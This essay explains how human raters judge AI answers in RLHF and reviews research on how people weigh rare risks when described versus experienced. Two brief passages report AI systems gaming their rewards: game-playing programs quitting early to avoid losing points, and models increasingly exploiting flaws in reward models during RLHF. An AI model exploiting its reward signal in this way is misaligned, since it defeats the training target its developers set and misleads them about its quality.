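# Human feedback for AI training: judging described outcomes and experienced consequences

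## What do human raters see when they judge AI answers?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read an AI model's answers and record which ones they think are better, and developers use those records to train the model to produce answers that people judge favourably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. RLHF is appealing because nobody has to write a formula for success in advance. Hand-written formulas tend to have loopholes, and the survey mentions game-playing programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

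Raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users. They usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, before anyone has acted on it. This hardly matters for a poem, but it may matter a good deal for advice that nearly always works and occasionally does great harm, because psychologists have found that people treat rare outcomes differently when they read about a risk than when they experience it. If raters of AI answers make a similar mistake, developers need to know whether they give rare harms too much or too little weight, and whether it would help to show them simulated consequences or to train on real outcomes instead.

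### A computer question with two answers

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to free up space on a full disk. Answer A gives a single command that clears the space and saves the user an hour of sorting through files. On one machine in a hundred, it also wipes a project folder and destroys 500 hours of work, about three months of a full-time job. Answer B takes the user through sorting the files by hand, which is safe but saves no time.

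The usual way to compare the two is by expected value, the average result over many uses, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Answer A saves one hour every time and loses 500 hours in 1% of cases, so its expected value is 1 − 0.01 × 500 = 1 − 5 = −4 hours. Answer B's is zero, so B is better by an average of four hours per use, even though A is better for 99 users in 100. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, find this principle in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, in its advice to weigh a good or an evil together with the chance that it happens.

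Which answer is better depends on how likely the loss is. At a probability of 0.2%, or one in 500, the two answers have equal expected value, and below that A is better. To choose well, a rater must judge whether the risk is above or below 0.2%. A rater who never thinks of the project folder in effect treats the risk as zero and picks A. This is an extreme case of underweighting, which means choosing as if a rare event were less likely than it is. A rater who rejects any command that deletes files picks B, which happens to be right. But the same rater would also reject A if the folder were in danger on only one machine in 10,000, where A's expected value is a gain of 0.95 hours. That would be overweighting, which means choosing as if a rare event were more likely than it is.

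(Expected value counts the loss of 500 hours as exactly 500 times as bad as the loss of one. A user who finds the loss of three months' work worse than that has even more reason to prefer B.)

### From a label to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. A model writes two answers to the same user request. A rater reads both and records a label, such as "answer A is better than answer B". If several raters have judged the same pair, developers combine their labels, for instance by majority vote. They then use thousands of labels to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer, including answers that no person has read. Finally, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some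 developers skip the reward model and train the original model directly on the labels, with methods such as direct preference optimization.

The core intuition behind asking raters to compare answers is that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

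P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks Answer A over Answer B. The reward model gives the two answers scores rA and rB, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher than B, 88% if A scores two points higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

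In training, developers work backwards from the labels to find the scores that make those labels most probable. If 90 raters in 100 chose the quick command over the careful instructions, the best-fitting lead for A would be about 2.2 points.

The formula contains no term for hours saved or lost. The score rA is a prediction about raters, so the 500 lost hours can affect it only by affecting what raters choose. One of the method's assumptions, according to Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, is that a higher reward goes with better behaviour. That assumption holds for the disk question only if raters notice the folder. If enough raters make the same mistake, it becomes part of the model's training target.

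A label can also lose the size of a difference. Raters often mark their preference on a scale, either with five points from "A much better" to "B much better" or with eight points and no option for a tie. But Lambert notes that developers in several projects reduced these marks to a plain "A" or "B" before training the reward model. A rater who thinks B is slightly tidier and a rater who thinks B will save three months of work are then recorded the same way. Some newer pipelines keep more information. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, developers trained the reward model to predict a helpfulness score for each answer as well as the ranking. Even so, a preference only compares the two answers shown, so if both are wrong, one still goes into the data as the chosen answer.

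### The rating screen

The basic screen shows a prompt, two answers side by side, and a scale or a pair of buttons underneath. Consumer products often show just one answer with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Researchers have added to the basic screen in several ways, apparently to supply what they thought raters were missing.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) instructed raters to imagine that they had written the query themselves, to highlight passages in both answers before choosing between them, and to declare a tie only very rarely. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle personal information, raters read a short story about a situation, the user's instruction and two candidate final actions. They marked whether each action leaked something sensitive or left out something relevant, then gave an overall preference. This comes closer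 to judging consequences, since a leak is a kind of harm, but the raters had to recognise the leak from the text of the action and did not see what the recipient did with the information.

Among recent examples, raters were shown the most information in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026). Along with the query and the answers, they saw an analysis of what the searcher probably wanted and a set of retrieved reference notes. They scored each answer separately on matters such as factual grounding and safety before comparing the answers. This information might help a rater judge answers to the disk question if one of the notes warned about project folders, but the rater would still have to work out how often the problem occurs.

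By contrast, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) told raters to "judge only the visible text" and not to speculate about anything beyond it. That is sensible in a study of prose style, where guesses about which system wrote what would spoil the ratings. But raters need to think beyond the text to label answers to the disk question well, and the same rule would forbid that.

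None of these screens shows what happened after someone followed the answer. They come from research papers, though, and practice at the large companies is harder to see. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Whether a vote for Answer A is an error also depends on what the label is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for a rater: extending the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for, supplying evidence about some fact, and exercising authority as a representative of the public. If developers ask which answer people prefer and treat the reply as a decision by the public, a vote for A is hard to call wrong. But the disk question also involves a fact, which is that A's users lose four hours on average, regardless of who prefers it. A rater's label is good evidence about that only if the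 rater is in a position to know. The possibility that raters misjudge risk is therefore most troubling when developers treat labels as evidence about facts.

### Human labels beside AI judges and automatic checks

Human ratings are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside two alternatives. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. With rubric rewards, an AI judge (a language model that supplies labels in place of a human rater) grades the answer against a list of explicit criteria. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on both of these alternatives as a standard stage of development.

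*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA combined RLHF and automatic checks in the same training stage of the larger model, Super. Each answer went to whichever scorer suited the task. A competitive-programming solution, for instance, earned 1 if it got full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA also trained several specialist models and had the final model learn from them. One specialist, trained mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data, handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of this learning and 30% in the second. Preference data therefore still had a substantial share in late 2026, chiefly where the aim was good conversation.

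Automatic checks also miss some problems. A program could run Answer A's command on a test machine and confirm that the disk has free space afterwards. It would detect the lost folder only if the test machine had such a folder and somebody had thought to check for it.

Much of the human influence now passes through AI judges. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads a conversation and two answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores and ranks them. Its training method was built around HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference labels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used people's comparisons of research reports to train a model to write rubrics, which an AI judge then applied. Such judges are useful but can be exploited. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports that more capable models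 increasingly find flaws in the reward model during RLHF, and that judges able to reason reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

The companies behind the best-known assistants disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions paid workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". For the later Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback among the possible training data. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes a 2025 update to ChatGPT that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. None of these documents gives the proportions of human and AI preference data, and Lambert writes that the balance in the latest models is unknown. Cost is a reason to use AI judges, since he puts even a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000.

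### What the rater knows, and what the rater stands to lose

Saying that raters lack "experience" of the answers they judge can mean three separate things: they don't know the outcome, they are told its probability as a number instead of seeing a sample of cases one at a time, or they don't suffer the consequences when things go wrong. These combine differently in four situations.

| Situation | Does the rater know the outcome? | How does the probability reach the rater? | Does the rater bear the cost? |
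|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Answer A | No | Usually not at all | Only a user who goes on to follow it |
| Reading Answer A with a stated 1% risk of losing 500 hours | No | As a number | Only a user who goes on to follow it |
| Seeing a simulated consequence of Answer A | Yes, a simulated one | As a sample, one case per simulation | No |
| Following Answer A and living with the result | Yes, the real one | As a sample, one case per use | Yes |

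The rater gives an immediate rating in the top two rows, before the consequences are known, and a hindsight rating in the bottom two, after real or simulated consequences are known.

Real cases can combine features from different columns. A paid annotator who reads a support ticket from a user whose folder vanished learns about a real outcome but isn't affected by it. A user who clicks thumbs-up as soon as the disk has free space again is giving an immediate rating, even though they are the person most affected by the missing folder and may not discover the loss until the following week.

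Psychologists distinguish two kinds of decision, which match only part of the table. In a decision from description, people choose after reading the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in the second row. In a decision from experience, they choose after meeting outcomes one at a time, with no probabilities stated. The systematic difference between the choices people make in the two cases is called the description-experience gap. Ordinary rating fits neither category. The rater of Answer A reads a description, but it leaves out the probability and often doesn't mention the folder.

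Simulation would not automatically give raters that number either. A rater who sees one accurate simulated run of Answer A has a 99% chance of seeing an hour saved and nothing lost.

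## How differently do people choose when risks are described and when they are experienced?

Psychologists study this with gambles for small sums of money. Gambles are a poor model of most advice, but they let an experimenter show one group the printed odds and have another group learn the odds of the same gamble by sampling its outcomes.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, use vaccination to show why the difference could matter outside a laboratory. Parents who look up a childhood vaccine may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Their doctor has access to the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure. If a rare event counts for more when people read about it, parents and doctors can disagree about the vaccine without either of them having a fact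 wrong. (Whether to back up a hard drive is another of their examples, and they class it as a decision people usually make from experience.)

### Four ways to present the same gamble

One choice in that paper is between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32 points, otherwise losing nothing. The gamble's average loss is 3.2 points, so the certain loss is slightly better.

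In the description condition, participants read the two options with their probabilities and pick one. The experimenter then plays out the chosen option for money.

In the other three conditions, participants don't see the probabilities. They see two blank buttons and know only that each has its own set of possible outcomes. One button always gives −3. The other gives −32 with 10% probability and 0 otherwise, regardless of earlier results.

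In free sampling, participants press the buttons in any order and as often as they like. They see the result of each press and pay nothing for it. When they feel ready, they choose one button to play for real, and only that last draw counts.

In partial feedback, every press counts from the start. Participants make a fixed number of choices, 100 in some experiments and 400 in others, and after each one they see what the button they pressed paid. They can learn about the risky button only by risking money on it. Full feedback is the same except that participants also see what the other button would have paid, so they learn about both buttons whichever they press.

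To compare the conditions, experimenters assign different people to each one, shuffle the order of the problems and vary which side of the screen the risky option is on. For the description and free-sampling groups, they measure the share of people who choose the risky option. For the feedback groups, they can use the share who choose it in the final round or the average over all rounds.

In all three experience conditions, people learn the probabilities by sampling outcomes instead of being told them, but only the feedback conditions make them bear the consequences of each outcome while they are still learning. Someone in free sampling can see the loss of 32 five times without losing anything.

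### The 2004 experiment

Hertwig and colleagues compared description with free sampling. They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa and put half in each condition. Each student faced three of six problems, so every percentage in the table comes from 25 people. Each point was worth two cents, on top of a $4.50 participation fee, so the loss of 32 points cost 64 cents. Students in the sampling condition pressed the two buttons a median of only 15 times in total per problem.

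| Gamble | Alternative | Rare event in the gamble | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 (bad) | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing (bad) | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 (good) | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing (good) | 72% | 44% |
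| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (good) | 64% | 44% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (good) | 64% | 12% |

People who sampled the options were more willing to risk a rare loss than people who read about them, but less willing to try for a rare gain. Twice as many samplers as readers took the 10% risk of losing 32 points. In the third row, which has the same numbers with the sign changed, only 20% of samplers tried for the 32 points, compared with 48% of readers.

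In all six rows, the direction of the difference depends on whether the rare event was good or bad. When it was bad, more people took the gamble after sampling than after reading a description, and when it was good, fewer did. This is what we would expect if rare events had less influence on people who had sampled than on people who had read about them. The samplers did not simply gamble on losses and play safe with gains, because the second and fourth rows show that most of them gambled for a gain of 4 and most declined to gamble on a loss of 4.

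The groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference in the fifth row was small enough to attribute to chance. Neither group chose especially well. Averaged over the six problems, readers chose the option with the higher expected value 51% of the time, and samplers chose it 41% of the time.

### What "weighting" means

Hertwig and colleagues conclude that people choose as if they underweight rare events when they learn about risks from experience and overweight them when the risks are described. The idea of a weight comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In that theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which can differ from the outcome's probability. The words "as if" matter because researchers infer these weights from people's choices, and nobody measured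 what participants were thinking.

If people take points at face value and give the gamble's loss of 32 a weight of w, the gamble is worth −32w to them and the certain loss is worth −3. The two are equal when w is 3/32, or about 9.4%. Anyone who takes the gamble has therefore chosen as if the loss of 32 had a weight below 9.4%. This counts as underweighting because the true probability is 10%.

That description could fit people who chose for very different reasons. One person might have pressed the risky button seven times without seeing the loss, and so not know it exists. If the loss has a 10% chance of appearing on each press, this happens to 48% of people who press seven times (0.9⁷ = 0.48). Another might have seen the loss and judged its probability correctly, but not been much bothered by it. A third might have averaged the numbers each button had shown and picked the button with the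 higher average, without thinking about probabilities. The 2004 experiment certainly included people who never saw the rare outcome. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the 32.

The "as if" weight also comes from comparing people's choices with the true probabilities, which only the experimenter knows. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) stress this in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, because the frequency a person has seen can differ considerably from the true one. Someone who has seen no losses in seven presses and takes the gamble is responding sensibly to the evidence, but still counts as underweighting the chance of a loss.

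Another difficulty is the assumption that people take the points at face value. If losing 32 points doesn't feel fully ten times as bad as losing 3, a person who gives the rare loss exactly the right weight may still take the gamble. This affects readers and samplers equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But the experiment gives firm support only to a relative claim, that rare events counted for less after sampling than after reading. It is harder to establish whether they counted for less than they should have, and later experiments give a less clear answer.

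### The size of the gap across many studies

With 25 people in each group, a difference of 36 percentage points has a standard error of about 13, so the figures from 2004 could be far from the true values. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) provides a much better estimate. Wulff and colleagues asked other researchers for their raw data instead of relying on published averages, and have since released the collection as a *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018). The collection covers 28 publications in which people could sample outcomes without being paid for each draw. In the 80 data sets, 4,400 participants made 45,239 choices from experience, and 2,208 participants made 31,353 choices from description.

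They defined the gap in two ways. The first follows the logic of the 2004 experiment. For each problem, they worked out which option looks better to someone who underweights the rare event, then subtracted the percentage of readers who chose it from the percentage of samplers who did. In the first row of the table above, the gap is 72 − 36 = 36 points. The second definition uses a later version of prospect theory, with settings that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 from choices with stated odds. Those settings overweight rare events. The gap is how much less often the theory correctly predicts samplers' choices than readers' choices. The two definitions made the same prediction for only 67% of the choices from experience, so it is useful to have both.

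To estimate the size of the gap, Wulff and colleagues used only data sets in which people sampled freely, a comparable group read descriptions, and the researchers weren't trying to shrink the difference. The gap went in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets under the first definition and in 29 of 35 under the second. They found some signs of publication bias, but correcting for it didn't change the results.

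| Choices | Gap by the first definition (percentage points) | Gap by the second definition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 9.7 | 13.4 |
| One safe option, one risky | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| Two risky options | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| One safe option, rare event up to about 15% | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| One safe option, rare event more likely than that | 17.1 | 18.0 |

So the gap is real, but the original experiment made it look larger than it usually is. Four of the 2004 problems had a safe option and their average gap was 36 points, compared with about 20 for problems of that type in the meta-analysis. (Hertwig and Wulff's later review gives slightly lower figures from the same meta-analysis: 18.7 points with a safe option and 7 with two risky ones.)

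The overall average of 9.7 points is not very informative because it depends heavily on which problems researchers happened to use. Only 28% of the choices in the analysis involved a safe option, and two recent studies supplied more than half of the rest. The disk question from the previous section pairs a risky answer with a safe one, and its rare event is a loss with a probability of 1%, lower than any in the 2004 experiment. If the laboratory results carry over at all, they predict a large gap for this kind of choice.

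Wulff and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two kinds of problem to how researchers measure the gap. When both options contain a rare event, underweighting can pull a person in both directions at once, and the effects may cancel out. Overweighting and underweighting predicted the same choice, making it impossible for a gap to show up, in 40% of the choices between two risky options but only 13% of those with a safe one. The small gap for two risky options therefore doesn't prove that people weigh described and experienced rare events in the same way whenever neither option is safe.

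The gap also grows as the event becomes rarer. Hertwig and Wulff report an average gap of 13.3 points for probabilities of 5% or less. That is lower than the 23.5 in the table because it pools problems with and without a safe option. Hertwig and colleagues acknowledged that they chose the 20% limit for calling an event "rare" somewhat arbitrarily, and nobody has shown that people treat a 19% chance differently from a 21% chance.

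Paying participants a bonus that depended on their choices made no detectable difference to the gap. This is mildly reassuring for applying the results to unpaid or flat-rate judgements, but the bonuses were worth only a few cents a point, so they don't show how people would behave with three months of work at stake. Practice did seem to matter, since the gap was smaller for problems that came later in a session, though only a small subset of the studies had recorded the order. The gap was larger for losses than for gains under the second definition, but there was no difference under the first.

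### When every draw costs money

Wulff and colleagues' main analysis covers free sampling, but in an appendix they also analyzed partial feedback, using published averages from nine data sets. When they compared only problems with a safe option, the gaps were similar, at 22.8 points for partial feedback and 19.7 for sampling by the first definition. Across all problems, the gap was larger for partial feedback than for sampling (21.4 points versus 9.7 by the first definition, and 18.6 versus 13.4 by the second), but 86% of the partial-feedback choices had a safe option, compared with 28% of the sampling ones. The gaps in individual feedback data sets ranged from 39 points to 2 points in the opposite direction.

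A second meta-analysis, *The description-experience gap* (Viúdez, Keating and Arantes, 2021), puts more emphasis on feedback and covers 31 publications and 5,009 participants. It came out three years after the first, but its literature search ended in May 2017 and many of the experiments are the same, so it is more of a cross-check than new evidence. It also found larger gaps when one option was safe and when the event was rarer. The average gap was 0.58 standard deviations with feedback and 0.35 with sampling. These averages are probably too high, because they ignore the direction of each difference, so chance differences in either direction add to them. As expected, people who had experienced the gamble chose it more often than those given a description when its rare event was bad, and less often when it was good.

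The size of the gap may depend on how the risk is described. In their results, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations when the description gave probabilities and 0.30 when it used another format, such as "2 tickets in 10" or a pie chart. But only 20 of the 264 comparisons used another format, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

The cleanest comparison of the set-ups comes from a single experiment with 120 psychology students in Australia. Camilleri and Newell (2011), in *When and why rare events are underweighted*, gave every group the same four problems, each with a safe option. They had everyone in the experience groups take 100 draws per problem, so that almost everyone would see the rare event. The frequencies people saw were typically within two or three percentage points of the true ones.

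| Condition | Chose the option that underweighting favours |
|---|---|
| Description | 37.5% |
| Sampling, 100 draws without payment | 51.9% |
| Partial feedback, choice on the 100th round | 76.3% |
| Full feedback, choice on the 100th round | 75.0% |

People who sampled without payment departed from the readers' pattern, but their choices split almost evenly. People clearly chose as if they underweighted rare events only when each draw had consequences. Hertwig and colleagues had argued that sampling and feedback were much the same, because their results for the six problems correlated at 0.93 with those of an earlier feedback experiment by Barron and Erev. But the samplers in their 2004 study took few draws and often missed the rare event. In Camilleri and Newell's experiment, samplers had ample chance to see it, and the results of the two set-ups differed by more than 20 points.

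The design doesn't quite show that bearing the consequences is what matters, because the feedback groups also made 100 real choices while the samplers made one, and the full-feedback group took part after the other three had finished. Camilleri and Newell attribute the difference to the combination of repetition and consequences, and suggest that people may simply fall into the habit of repeating their last choice. Still, the result suggests that showing people a long series of outcomes that have no consequences for them may not reproduce real experience.

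### Results that shrink or reverse the gap

The earliest challenge came from Fox and Hadar (2006). *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* reanalyzed the data from the original 2004 experiment, using the frequencies each participant had actually seen instead of the true probabilities. Most of the samplers' choices then fitted ordinary prospect theory, including its overweighting of small probabilities, about as well as the readers' choices did. In Fox and Hadar's own replication with 46 students, 60% of choices went against prospect theory's predictions based on the true probabilities, while 63% agreed with its predictions based on the participants' own estimates.

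The samplers still chose differently from the readers, but this changes what we can infer about them, since people can hardly be blamed for ignoring an event they have never seen. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, add that the two conditions differ in what people know as well as in how they learn it. A description lists every possible outcome, while a sampler may not find out that one of them exists. Wulff and colleagues agree that small samples are the largest cause of the gap, but conclude that they are not the only one.

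*An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) reports a more recent test with 198 participants in Nottingham. Each gamble was a deck of 40 virtual cards in two colours, one of which won a larger prize. One group read the percentage of each colour. Three groups turned over all 40 cards one by one, so what they saw matched the true odds exactly. The remaining group turned over only 18 cards, a number the experimenters chose to make an exact match impossible. Everyone then chose between the gamble and a certain sum equal to its expected value.

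People who had read the percentages made choices consistent with overweighting more often than people in the four experience groups, by 9.35 percentage points. Cubitt and colleagues note that this is close to the meta-analysis average of 9.7. But their participants always had a safe option, and Wulff and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points for problems of that kind, so the effect in Nottingham was about half the usual size. A smaller effect makes sense because most of the Nottingham participants had seen accurate samples. In each of the three groups that saw the whole deck, the difference from those who read the percentages went in the usual direction but was too small to rule out chance. The difference was largest, and clearly significant, among people whose 18 cards contained too few of the rare colour.

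Cubitt and colleagues also estimated decision weights from a longer series of choices, allowing for the possibility that the value people place on money isn't proportional to the amount. When samples were accurate, people generally overweighted rare events after both description and experience, though there were signs that they did so less after experience, mainly when no record of the cards stayed on the screen. On this evidence, experience without payment for each draw weakens overweighting but doesn't turn it into underweighting unless the sample contains too few rare events.

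A few experiments have found the opposite of the usual gap. Cubitt and colleagues cite 2016 work by Glöckner and colleagues, in which people who sampled outcomes appeared to overweight rare events more than people who read descriptions did. Most of the problems in those experiments offered two risky options, and the meta-analysis found only a small gap for that kind of choice.

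## Why do stated rare events count for too much and experienced ones for too little?

The simplest reason rare events have so little influence on choices made from experience is that many people never encounter them. Wulff and colleagues examined 40,246 choices by people who had decided for themselves when to stop sampling. The median number of draws was 20 across both options combined, and 14 when one option was safe. In 36% of the choices, the person had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes, typically the rare one.

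People who read a description can't miss an outcome in this way. When they err, they tend to give rare outcomes too much weight, which needs a separate explanation.

### How small samples hide rare events

Suppose many people each use Answer A, the quick command from the disk question, on 20 different machines, with a 1% risk of losing a project folder each time. About 82% of them (0.99^20) will lose nothing. Another 16.5% will lose one folder, which gives them a loss rate of 5%, five times the true one. The other 1.7% will lose two or more. Everyone's loss rates average to the correct 1%, so the samples taken together are unbiased, even though most people never see the command fail.

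This lopsidedness is a property of the binomial distribution, which describes how often an event with probability p turns up in N independent draws. Its skewness, a measure of how far it leans to one side, is

(1 − 2p)/√(Np(1 − p))

The number of losses a person sees in 20 draws has a skewness of 0.6 when the probability of a loss is 10% and 2.2 when it is 1%. For a coin toss, the skewness is zero. A positive value means a long tail on the high side. Nobody can see fewer than zero losses, so a few people who see far more than expected balance a larger number who see slightly fewer.

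| True probability | Expected number in 20 draws | People who see fewer | People who see exactly that number | People who see more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 10% | 2 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 82% | Impossible | 18% |

Most people who use the command fewer than 69 times will never see the 1% loss, and it takes 299 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing one. This fits the claim by Wulff and colleagues that, in any finite sample, most people will see a rare outcome less often than expected. The claim is a little too strong as a general rule, since if an outcome has a 10% chance and people draw 20 times, only 39% of them see it less often than expected.

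Fox and Hadar show how this affected one problem in the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, a choice between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and a 25% chance of winning 3. If 100 people try each button eight times, about 82 of them get only zeros from the first button, and about 10 get only zeros from the second. About 73 people therefore choose between a button that has never given them points and one that has.

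One explanation for why people stop so early, which Wulff and colleagues take from earlier work by Hertwig and Pleskac, is that small samples exaggerate the difference between the options. The choice then feels easy, so there seems little point in sampling more. For example, an 80% chance of winning 4 points is worth 3.2 on average, barely more than a certain 3. But about a third of people who draw from it five times see five wins, so to them the choice looks like 4 points against 3. In the meta-analysis, the median difference between the two options' average payoffs was about 40% of the larger average in people's samples, compared with 19% in the descriptions.

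Larger stakes help somewhat. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues cite, a tenfold increase in pay raised the typical sample from 11 draws to 33. But even if people took all 33 draws from the risky option, 72% of them would never see a loss that has a 1% chance of occurring on each draw.

### Recency

People may also give more weight to what they saw last, called recency, which would effectively shrink an already small sample. Someone who draws 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 12% chance of never seeing one. If only the last ten draws influence the choice, the chance that no loss affects it rises to 35%.

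Earlier studies disagreed about whether later draws count for more. Of 21 data sets that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten showed this recency effect, nine showed no effect of order, and two showed early draws counting for more. The researchers split each person's draws into an earlier and a later part, found the option with the higher average in each, and checked which part better predicted the person's choice. When people decided when to stop drawing, the later part predicted better by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on where the researchers made the split. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, the difference disappeared.

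Poor memory is therefore an unlikely explanation. The fixed samples were longer on average, so forgetting should have produced more recency in them, not less. A better explanation is that people stop sampling when they see something decisive. A person who draws a loss of 32 and immediately settles on the safe button will have that loss at the end of the sequence, even if they remember every earlier draw perfectly. Wulff and colleagues don't consider the question settled, and they point out that such stopping can't produce underweighting of rare events by itself. Recency seems to be a minor cause of the gap, at least when sampling is free.

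### Is sampling error the whole explanation?

Fox and Hadar think experienced rare events count for too little almost entirely because people see them too seldom. They separate three possible causes. A person may see the event too seldom (sampling error), misjudge how often they saw it (judgement error), or judge its frequency correctly but give it too little weight in the choice. Only the last is underweighting in prospect theory's sense.

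Their reanalysis of the 2004 data tested the first of these. Prospect theory correctly predicted 63% of the readers' choices. For the samplers, it predicted 27% of choices from the true probabilities and 69% from the frequencies they had seen. Their follow-up experiment tested the second by asking participants to estimate the probabilities after sampling. The estimates were off by about six percentage points on average and had a median correlation of 0.97 with what people had seen, though the correlation was 0.84 among the gambles with low probabilities. If people see too few rare events but remember them well and weigh them normally, there is no need for a second theory of choice.

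However, the 69% includes many choices that almost any theory would predict. Someone who has never seen the 32-point prize is choosing between nothing and 3 points, and will probably take the 3. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, where most samplers never saw the prize, prospect theory predicted 84% of choices correctly. In the two problems with an 80% chance of winning or losing 4, where the rare event was common enough for most people to see it, prospect theory predicted 56% and 52% correctly, which is close to chance. Fox and Hadar showed convincingly that sampling error matters a great deal, but their data provide much less evidence about how people treat rare events that they have seen.

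Researchers have tested whether the gap goes away when sampling error is removed. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, had people sample the entire set of outcomes and still found a gap. Other researchers have had people draw 100 times, controlled the draws so that the frequencies came out right, or given participants a description of the exact sample someone else had drawn. Wulff and colleagues put the average gap across such experiments at 14.8 percentage points, but individual results range from 3.5 to 26.1. Both extremes come from the same experiment by Camilleri and Newell, and the lower figure is for the trials where people's experience matched the description.

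These methods also have side effects. Forcing someone to draw 100 times takes away the decision about when to stop, and copying one person's sample into another person's description can produce choices as trivial as "nothing or 3 points". Wulff and colleagues instead searched their collection for choices in which people had happened to see roughly the true frequencies, within a tenth of the correct value. They found 3,681, or 8.9% of the choices they searched. Six problems had enough of these choices for a separate comparison, and in five of them, samplers still chose as if rare events counted for less than they did for readers.

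This makes it hard to maintain that the gap is only sampling error. But the gap could exist even if samplers don't underweight what they have seen. They might pick the option with the higher average so far, a strategy that Hertwig and Pleskac call the natural-mean heuristic. It doesn't use probabilities, and if the sample is accurate, it gives a rare event exactly the influence it should have. Readers who overweight the event will still choose differently. The data fit this explanation reasonably well. People who had seen every outcome chose the option with the higher average in their sample 66% of the time, and people who had missed an outcome did so 89% of the time. Readers chose the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time.

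Attempts to measure the weights directly have given conflicting results. Wulff and colleagues list 32 analyses of decisions from experience. Twelve found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, three found overweighting that was weaker than in description, one found weights close to the true probabilities, and two were inconclusive. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the problems researchers used. In Wulff and colleagues' own exploratory analysis, samplers gave events weights close to their probabilities when one option was safe, but overweighted rare events when both options were risky.

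When people sample freely, sampling error probably causes most of the gap, and much of the rest probably comes from readers giving rare events too much weight. Repeated choices with real payoffs may be different, because Camilleri and Newell's participants chose as if they underweighted rare events when every draw counted, and neither sampling error nor simple averaging explains this.

### Uncertainty, memory and format

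A sample also leaves people unsure of the true loss rate, which a stated probability gives directly. By the usual 5% standard, a person who has used Answer A 20 times without a loss can't rule out a loss rate as high as 14%. If they had lost one folder in those 20 uses, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

In a 2022 paper on decisions from samples, Klingebiel and Zhu argue that comparisons of description and experience often mix up two differences. One is whether people read the information or experience it. The other is whether it consists of true probabilities or only of frequencies in a sample. True probabilities let a person work out for certain which option has the higher expected value. A sample gives only some degree of statistical confidence, and Klingebiel and Zhu argue that people respond to that degree. If they are right, some of what looks like a bias in experience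 is a reasonable response to thin evidence.

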